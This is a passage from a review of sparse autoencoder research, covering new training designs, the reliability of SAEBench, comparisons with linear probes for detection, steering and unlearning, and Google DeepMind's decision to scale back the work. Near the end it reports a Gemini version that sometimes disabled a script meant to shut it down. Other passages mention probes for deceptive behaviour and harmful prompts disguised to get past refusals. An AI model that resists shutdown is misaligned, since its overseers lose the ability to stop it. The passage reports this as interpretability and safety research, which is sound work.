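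A cosmetic change can lower the penalty. With p_0 at 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. Five latents that split those tokens evenly, each firing on 10% of all tokens, incur a total of 5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 1, and they may be just as hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and call it "sweeping the problem under the rug". They had not tried the new SAEs on steering or probing, and were unsure whether the SAEs were an improvement. If Sun and colleagues are right that many frequently firing latents reflect real signals, the penalty may also suppress something the model represents.

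One commenter objected that the new term was ad hoc because it did not relate to any principled definition. A member of the team replied that ad hoc training methods often work well if the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed, but doubted that automatic interpretability scores measure that.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption usually gets worse as dictionaries grow. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent it by training several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. If the sizes are m_1 < m_2 < … < m_n, the loss is

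L(x) = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_n‖²

plus a small term that revives unused latents. The reconstruction x̂_j uses only the first m_j latents. With sizes of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents contribute to all three reconstructions and must rebuild the activation alone in the first. This pushes them towards general concepts. The last 12,000 contribute only to the largest reconstruction, so they can specialise.

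The earlier example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Its activation is **s** + **h**, where **s** represents "starts with S" and **h** represents the word itself. Suppose the general latent is in the small dictionary and the "short" latent is only in the larger one. If the general latent fires on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs **s** and misses **h**, for a squared error of 1. If absorption stops the general latent from firing, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction loss. It reduces a penalty on activation strengths by only about 0.59λ, or 0.12 when λ is 0.2, so training now favours keeping the general latent active.

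This protection is incomplete. If both latents are in the smallest dictionary, every reconstruction includes both and the extra loss disappears. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the dictionary sizes at random for each training batch, which makes two latents less likely to always appear together. Training a general latent to reconstruct inputs without the more specific latents can also distort it. If one S word in ten is "short", the single direction that best reconstructs all S words lies about 6 degrees from **s**, towards **h**.

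Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data in which specific features occurred only alongside general ones. In an ordinary SAE, the latent for a general feature stopped firing when a specific feature was present, but in the Matryoshka SAE it stayed active. The Matryoshka SAE's latent directions also matched the true ones with only small overlaps. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption and less similar latent directions than standard designs, but left slightly more variance unexplained. The team concluded that simple changes to training could reduce faults many people had considered fundamental.

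### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared seven designs using more than 200 SAEs. The main comparison used Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Two of its eight tests are loss recovered, which scores the splice test, and auto-interpretation. The other six work as follows:

- **Sparse probing** measures how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept using only a few latents.
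- **Absorption** extends the first-letter test to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed work.
- **RAVEL** is a fact-editing test of the kind Korznikov and colleagues used.
- **Unlearning** measures whether suppressing latents lowers the model's score on hazardous biology questions but not on other subjects.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier for profession that has also learned to rely on gender. It measures how much the classifier improves when researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender.
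- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** measures whether switching off the latents for one category damages only that category's classifier.

At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK gave the best reconstructions, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training) and the original ReLU design. Every newer design also did better than ReLU on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But ReLU was competitive on unlearning, and large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were best at detecting a concept with one latent.

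Among the newer designs, better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on other metrics. BatchTopK and TopK led on reconstruction, but Matryoshka SAEs beat them on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at typical L0 values. Gated SAEs reconstructed better than p-annealing but had more absorption. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and auto-interpretation for every design. They also increased absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR scores for most designs while generally raising Matryoshka's. Matryoshka's SCR advantage did not appear in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model of that size may represent the tested concepts too weakly.

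### How far SAEBench can be trusted

A year later, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests. Chanin led the original study of absorption and co-authored SAEBench. For part of the audit, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, and built a "perfect" SAE from the 4,096 most common features. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. When SCR switched off 50 or more latents, SAEs closer to the true features tended to score lower. TPP scores at the standard setting did not correlate with how well the latents matched the true features. On real activations, TPP scores fell during training whenever the test switched off 50 or more latents. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

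Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A researcher who makes a small design change and runs the benchmark once may therefore favor one version because of chance. This problem affects the whole history of redesigns, because researchers often adopted changes based on small differences in such scores.

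Matryoshka's wins on SCR and TPP, two of its five, are now weak evidence. Sparse probing tracked the known features fairly well, but Chanin estimates that differences below about 3.5 percentage points are unreliable for a single run using one latent. RAVEL's overall score was repeatable, but nobody can check it against artificial data because it needs a real language model. Chanin did not audit the test for absorption, the fault Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce.

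Even the absorption result may depend on the setting. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 with matched budgets. BatchTopK had the lowest rate of complete first-letter absorption, at 21.4%, but Matryoshka did best when they extended the test to ten families of words, such as months and countries.

Some researchers still use the disputed tests. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied what happens to SAEs when developers remove some of a model's weights. They argue that reconstruction, absorption, SCR and TPP together are enough to detect the ways an SAE can fail. This claim is hard to reconcile with Chanin's results.

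### The 2026 designs

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that Matryoshka latents are still often redundant and vary between training runs. They trained a sequence of SAEs with about 65,000 latents, each time keeping the encoder directions of the latents that most affected the model's predictions. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. Reusing their encoder directions in new SAEs improved several SAEBench scores. The new SAEs share these directions by construction, so the overlap is not evidence that the latents are real features.

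Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training text instead of the SAE and keep the same loss formula. They replace 30% of tokens at random with "..." before passing the text to the language model, to break up the co-occurrences that encourage absorption. They also suspected that training that rewards shortcuts causes both absorption and poor performance on unfamiliar data. If so, masking should improve both.

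At an L0 of 20, masking raised the absorption score, where higher is better, from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia 160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over eight datasets that differed from the training data, classifiers built on the latents improved by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma, but remained worse than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Narayanaswamy and colleagues thus confirmed a prediction about more than the original fault, though the effect was small. On Gemma, masking made absorption slightly worse at L0 values of 80 and 160.

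Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAEs change the design more deeply by replacing individual latents with groups of directions. One group can then represent a feature with several dimensions, such as the months of the year arranged in a circle. The encoder computes a vector of a few numbers for each group, and the SAE keeps the groups whose vectors have the greatest magnitude. A second penalty shrinks dimensions that a group does not need. In the GPT-2 comparison, the SAE had 4,096 groups of six directions and used 20 groups per token, for a total of 120 numbers, the same as the other designs.

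Complete first-letter absorption fell to 8.7%. The researchers also tested whether the units that detect a family of words, such as days of the week, reveal which member is present. Using at most six directions per family, subspace-aware SAEs identified the member 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary design. In Mistral 7B, adding a vector from the month group raised the probability that the next token was a month from 5.6% to 78.7%. Random vectors or vectors from another group raised it to at most 8.3%. The steering result is use-novel, although the controls do not show whether a simpler steering method would work as well.

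These gains came with somewhat worse reconstruction, and the auto-interpretation score fell to 83.2%, compared with 86.3–88.4% for the ordinary designs. A group of six directions is probably harder to summarise in one description. The word-family test also compared whole groups with individual latents, which favours the groups because they are larger.

### Progress or patching?

Every design except the subspace-aware one leaves the four core assumptions intact. Subspace-aware SAEs give up the claim that each concept is a single direction, but keep the assumptions that few concepts are active at once and that researchers can find them without labels. A direction is a subspace with one dimension, so the change could count as a gradual development of the core assumptions. It also makes them less restrictive, since six directions can fit more data than one.

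The strong version of the core claim, that features are a model's real units, still lacks an important confirmation, because none of these studies shows that a redesign made separately trained dictionaries agree without forcing them to share directions. The verdicts below apply Lakatos's criteria, which the designers did not use.

| Design | Prediction beyond the fault, and whether anyone checked it | Verdict | Case against the verdict |
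|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | The penalty also spoils directions, so rescaling is not enough. Its designers confirmed this. | Modest progress | The gain is in reconstruction, with no clear gain in interpretability. |
| TopK | None that matters beyond better control of sparsity and reconstruction. | Useful repair | It recovered known features better than later designs on artificial data. |
| BatchTopK | Tokens need different numbers of latents. Better reconstruction supports this. | Useful repair | It also beats ReLU on several other tests. |
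| JumpReLU | Little beyond better reconstruction. | Repair that left a problem with frequent latents | Those latents may reflect real signals. |
| End-to-end | Fewer latents can preserve the model's behaviour. Its designers confirmed this, but training targets that behaviour directly. | Unproven | A tool for explaining outputs should focus on what affects them. |
| Frequency penalty | None. | Patch | Its designers offered it as an experiment and stated its weaknesses. |
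| Matryoshka | Larger dictionaries can keep general concepts. SAEBench largely confirmed this. | Progress, with the broadest support | Two of its five wins rest on unreliable tests, and its lead on first letters did not recur in GPT-2. |
| Masked regularisation | Reducing shortcuts should help on unfamiliar data. Its designers found small gains. | Weak progress | The gains may not hold at other settings, and direct classifiers still do better. |
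| Subspace-aware | One group should identify and steer a whole family of concepts. Its designers confirmed this for several families. | Promising, with a revised core | Larger units make some tests easier and are harder to describe. |

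## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at detecting, steering and removing known concepts?

Researchers have compared how well SAEs and simpler methods detect a known concept in a model's activations, steer the model towards it and remove it. In most of these comparisons, a simpler method has done as well or better.

### Detection on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers that use SAE latents with ordinary classifiers that use raw activations. It tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Several members of the team had worked on SAEs themselves. They had reason to expect the latents to help, because if latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data.

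To build their SAE probe, the team used an SAE to encode Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on the raw activations. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

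With so many SAEs and settings to try, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on almost any test set by luck. The team therefore chose methods as a practitioner would, before seeing the test results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on separate validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. A practitioner with both would choose the SAE probe and get a test AUC 0.01 lower than with logistic regression.

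Something like this happened with plentiful, balanced data. The procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of examples positive.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Distribution shift:** test examples that differ from the training data, for instance because they are in another language.

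SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in the first two settings, although the procedure chose them on as many as 40 datasets. In the other two, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both.

In one failure under distribution shift, a latent for "living room" detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French. The AUC fell because the latent does not fire on the French phrase at all. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones on the standard tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant.

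### Why Anthropic had found a slight advantage

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported more encouraging results, which they described as preliminary, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, classifiers that used latents did about as well as or slightly better than those that used raw activations. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded in schemes such as base64, the AUC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations. Raw activations did better on prompts written by people.

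The advantage depended on how the classifier combined activations across tokens. The Anthropic team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling. A latent that fires on a pathogen's name early in the prompt therefore still counts, even if it is inactive at the last token. They max-pooled the raw activations too, but Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this makes a weak baseline. The individual numbers in an activation vector usually have no meaning of their own, so their highest values carry little information.

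Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = a_1(v · x_1) + … + a_T(v · x_T), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / (exp(q · x_1) + … + exp(q · x_T))

Here x_t is the activation at token t of a text with T tokens, and q and v are learned directions. Direction v is used to compute each token's concept value, and q is used to compute its weight in the score. If one token has a concept value of 4 and a weight of 0.8, and the others have a concept value of zero, the score is 3.2 wherever that token appears in the text.

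When every method read only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes, which read the whole text, beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. That figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text, so more than half of the apparent wins came from giving the SAE probes more text to read. Gallifant and colleagues also reported that SAE classifiers beat last-token baselines, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the studies differ in other ways too, so pooling may not fully explain why their results disagree.

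Anthropic also found that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents. This makes good classification scores harder to interpret, because an SAE can evidently support a good classifier while leaving a lot of information about the concept in its error.

The Anthropic team also valued latents for showing what a classifier had learned. One latent that counted towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting. When the team added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier judged nearly all of them harmless. Phrases found in a similar way from the raw activations were far less effective. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used a latent for punctuation to find that the AI text in a dataset of human and AI-written text more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find this by running an ordinary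 logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly.

### Steering on AxBench

The steered Claude that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge was a striking demonstration, but it did not compare sparse autoencoders with other methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with several. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and tested how well each method could detect a concept and how well it could make the model write about it.

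The simplest competing method that works on activations is difference-in-means, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. In prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small addition to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. The trained methods had 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

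A language model judged each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of the three gives zero overall. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing in the concept at the cost of nonsense. The averages over the four layers were:

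| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting steered far better than SAEs, but the gap between SAEs and other directions was smaller. Difference-in-means beat SAEs in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and SAEs steered better than linear probes. A direction that detects a concept well can evidently be poor at producing it. Likewise, choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

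The choice of concepts partly favoured SAEs. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from published descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. However, they attribute some of the SAEs' poor performance to the quality of those descriptions, which a language model had written.

### Choosing better latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. They distinguished latents that track the input from latents that drive the output. For example, one latent fires on the word "primary", and strongly activating it made the model keep repeating "school". Another doesn't fire on the word "hair", but steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

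To find latents of the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most directly promotes. They then turn the latent up while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. The latent's output score is approximately

(1 − r/V) × p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score is high if the latent really does make its own tokens likely.

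On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2). Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores were already much higher, possibly because they used different instructions or the judge is unstable. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

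The filter also discards concepts, while the scores for competing methods cover all of them. If half of the latents score 0.6 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.3, and dropping the zeros doubles it without improving any latent. This doesn't help someone who needs one of the discarded concepts. The result is still useful, because researchers can use it to identify in advance which latents are worth trying.

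Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site and layer. On several sites, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained below prompting. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, so the tags may be easier targets. But the gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept score alone mostly closed, which suggests that bad descriptions had been part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering with latents a form of controlled damage that is less useful in production.

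Newer methods for selecting latents have not settled the question. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces a filter that uses a language model to judge each latent by what activates it and how it affects the output. On Gemma 2 2B, averaged over different shares of concepts kept, this filter performed 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter in that test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that no existing selection method improved steadily as researchers combined more of its top-ranked latents.

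Difference-in-means is also still hard to beat. In a 2026 benchmark reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which tested making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to raw activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. As of 2026, well-chosen latents can approach LoRA on some concepts, but SAEs don't beat prompting on AxBench in any of these studies.

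### Removing dangerous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested whether SAEs could make a model unlearn hazardous biology. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, answered 44% correctly, but guessing would give 25%, so they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orderings of the four answers.

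One experiment used a latent for evolution and natural selection and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero whenever it fired changed nothing, perhaps because other latents or the reconstruction error carried the same information. Setting it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. Performance on unrelated questions did not drop, even at −30. The edit worked for 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the answers, so its success depended partly on their order.

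A model that is certain of a wrong answer may not have forgotten the right one. Farrell and colleagues note that their method leaves the weights unchanged, so the original knowledge is still in them. To test whether the latent's direction matters or any large disturbance would do, they also tried pushing activations along random directions whenever the chosen latents fired. Unlearning became much worse in Gemma 2 2B but worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B, so in the older model the SAE may have served only to detect the topic.

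Farrell and colleagues then edited up to 50 latents at once in Gemma 2 2B and compared this with RMU, which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method did more damage on unrelated questions about subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's predictions on web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the way people edit them would have to improve a lot before the method could compete.

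Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later methods that change the editing procedure. One first classifies the input and intervenes only when necessary, while others alter the model's weights so that the edit no longer depends on a separate program. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that these methods were tested in different ways, so nobody can yet say how much of any gain comes from the SAE.

### Removing concepts from image generators

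SAEs have had more success in diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *SAeUron* (2025) trains an SAE without concept labels, then suppresses the latents associated with an unwanted concept during generation. The paper reports the best results at the time on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts from image generators, and resistance to adversarial attacks. The method slows generation by about 10% and works less well on content that the SAE never saw in training.

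Several follow-ups have moved away from the original aim of learning without labels. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses supervised SAEs, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds each concept's identity to the training signal so that different concepts use different patterns of latents. *PEAK* (2026) uses latents to guide changes to the model's weights. These may be better tools, but the labels or weight changes could explain much of any success they have.

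### Does a labelled concept give supervised methods an unfair advantage?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that in all these tests, researchers specify the concept in advance. That favours a method trained on that one concept over an SAE, which has to spread its latents over everything in the model.

The reply explains much of the detection gap on AxBench. Choosing a latent with the same labelled examples raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the linear probe's 0.940. But counting words scored 0.914, so detecting these concepts may not have required much understanding of the model.

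Unequal access to labels does not explain the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, because their SAE probes had the same labels as the baselines. The SAE had already learned from a vast amount of unlabelled text, so it should have helped most when labels were scarce, but it didn't. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even probes using a model's true features might do only slightly better than ordinary probes. If so, their results are weaker evidence about whether features are real units than about whether SAEs are useful for probing.

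The reply doesn't help much with steering or removal either. Prompting needs only the name of the concept, with no labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair comparison because developers train models to follow instructions, but that doesn't matter to a user who just wants the model to write about baseball. In the unlearning study, Farrell and colleagues chose their latents by comparing hazardous with ordinary text, much as RMU does, so both methods had similar information.

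An SAE could still be worthwhile if one dictionary served many purposes. Wu and colleagues weakened this argument by training a supervised dictionary for about 16,000 concepts, which they say cost less than an SAE, although someone has to list the concepts first. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe. They find SAEs more compelling for discovery or for comparisons across many questions. Defending SAEs only as discovery tools would be a partial retreat in Lakatos's terms, because early SAE researchers also hoped to reliably monitor and precisely steer concepts they could already name.

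## Why did Google DeepMind scale back its work on sparse autoencoders?

In 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. In March 2025, the team announced that it was cutting back its SAE work. Its attempt to detect harmful requests with SAEs had gone badly, and other groups had reported similar results for probing, steering and unlearning.

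### The case for a practical test

Smith and colleagues had put much of their effort into SAEs, but they had no list of true features to check them against, so they found it hard to tell how well SAEs worked. They thought existing SAEs were far from finding true features, and were unsure whether such features exist. A rough approximation could still be useful if it helped people learn, for example, whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

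Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually be useful for something that ambitious, they should make something new possible now. This doesn't strictly follow, since a method may need years of work before it overtakes established ones. But they would have been encouraged by an SAE that worked in a different way from a good baseline, even if it only came close to matching it.

The team tested SAEs on recognising harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data, because it expected them to have an advantage there. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can learn patterns that separate the training examples only by chance. The team expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then be less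 likely to learn chance patterns, and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

### Detecting harmful requests

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probes were most reliable. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. The team disguised some harmful requests in ways that made them more likely to get past the model's refusals. Other disguised prompts contained alarming text but asked only for a harmless operation on it.

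The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different collections of prompts and included disguises that were not in the training data.

The team measured performance by AUROC, another name for the AUC. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation, and about 0.999 out of distribution. This means that on unfamiliar prompts, it ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in only about one pair in 1,000, which surprised the team.

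Single latents did far worse overall and could not fit the training data, although the best one came close to the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts in some cases. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap. With about 20, they fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution set, where the team had predicted they would do better.

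The existing SAEs for the chat model may have done worse than the linear probe because the team had trained them on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about equally well. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, though the measurements were noisy.

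The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to see whether the reconstructions had lost relevant information. These probes could draw on any number of latents.

| What the linear probe read | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Reconstructions from the original SAE | 0.0009 lower | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
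| Reconstructions from an SAE fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 lower | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

With a drop of 0.048, the probe puts about 49 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order, up from one. The reconstructions therefore kept nearly everything the probe needed for familiar prompts but seem to have lost some of what it needed for unfamiliar ones. Restricting a probe to a few latents cannot explain this loss, so at least part of the problem was in the SAEs themselves.

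The experiment is limited because the linear probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied with it. The results also cover only one concept and one model, and Smith and colleagues warn against drawing confident conclusions about other kinds of unfamiliar data.

### Faults in the data

The SAEs were more useful for finding flaws in the data before the main comparison began. When the team looked for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe trained on this data could have learned to treat questions as safe. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them.

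This probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, but thought they could plausibly have found such faults by other means given more time, as Kantamneni and colleagues had. They also point out that the faults are in the data, not the model, so someone training a probe on a large model could first check the data using SAEs for a smaller one.

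### Why the latents may have failed

A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears on any new prompt. Spurious correlations, like the question marks, hold for new prompts from the same source but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same source, so noise was not the problem. The SAE probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal. Smith and colleagues offer four explanations:

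- **Harmful intent is not simple.** Even a perfect SAE might have no small set of latents that matches what the people who labelled the prompts considered harmful.
- **The latents are not clean.** The concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned distorted versions of its parts.
- **The dictionary is incomplete.** Directions that matter may be missing, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
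- **Misleading patterns have latents too.** If an SAE represents spurious correlations as well as it represents the true signal, a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

The team suspected a mixture of causes. Better training could fix unclean latents or an incomplete dictionary. If latents for misleading patterns were to blame, researchers could remove them, but the team had already done something similar by cleaning the data. It would be a deeper problem if harmful intent had no simple description in latents, because people want to detect concepts like it. The team noted that the linear probe's strong generalisation counts against the idea that harmful intent is simply a vague concept.

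In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were also much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. This doubt weakens the experiment as a test of whether SAEs find real features. It does little to show that SAEs are useful, since someone who needs to detect harmful requests would still choose the linear probe.

The team's prediction was risky by Lakatos's criteria. Nobody had designed the SAEs to generalise to new disguises, so success would have been a new fact in the programme's favour. Fine-tuning on chat data was a reasonable repair, but it only partly worked. The failure is evidence mainly against the weak core, and only for this one use of SAEs.

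### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and that SAEs would "remain a tool in our toolkit". They stressed that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs and did not think them useless. They would consider returning to the research if they found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the main faults.

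The DeepMind team called its own results disheartening but not enough to change course, and gave more weight to results from across the field. Other groups had also reported negative results, including Apollo Research, which found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. SAEs had beaten proper baselines in only a few cases, mostly on niche or contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they outperform other methods.

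The decision was also about how to spend researchers' time. The field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when they might transform the rest of interpretability. Once that seemed unlikely, the team could judge the field "somewhat over invested" while still expecting SAEs to help in some situations. Sam Marks, who had led earlier work on circuits made from latents, commented below the post that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, the hope of listing all of a model's features, had good reason to be disappointed. He had less need to revise his own views because he had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations.

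Smith and colleagues recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs put less effort into small gains in reconstruction and more into fixing the faults that limit SAEs in practice. They praised Matryoshka SAEs as an example of such work. They also suggested looking for training methods that use less compute, since people who want only a useful approximation may not need the best possible dictionary.

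Google DeepMind scaled back its work on SAEs but still planned other interpretability research. In its March post, the team planned to study how training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. Google DeepMind also advertised jobs in a new Applied Interpretability subteam, set up to make models safer in production using techniques based on their internals. Some accounts made the cutback sound larger than it was. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) opens by stating that Google DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability, though it later more accurately identifies SAEs as the area affected.

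### The pragmatic approach

The team later moved away from the larger goal of reverse-engineering neural networks completely, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It would now choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI, measure progress on tasks that stand in for those problems, and try simple methods first. The team says this approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and includes methods that don't examine a model's internals, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

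In one of the team's examples, a version of Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They didn't need an SAE or any other tool for examining the model's internals.

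Google DeepMind later judged its own choices more harshly than it had in March. The team thought it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers could tell which SAE had the lower error, but not what that lower error made possible. The team felt that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, and that it had learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

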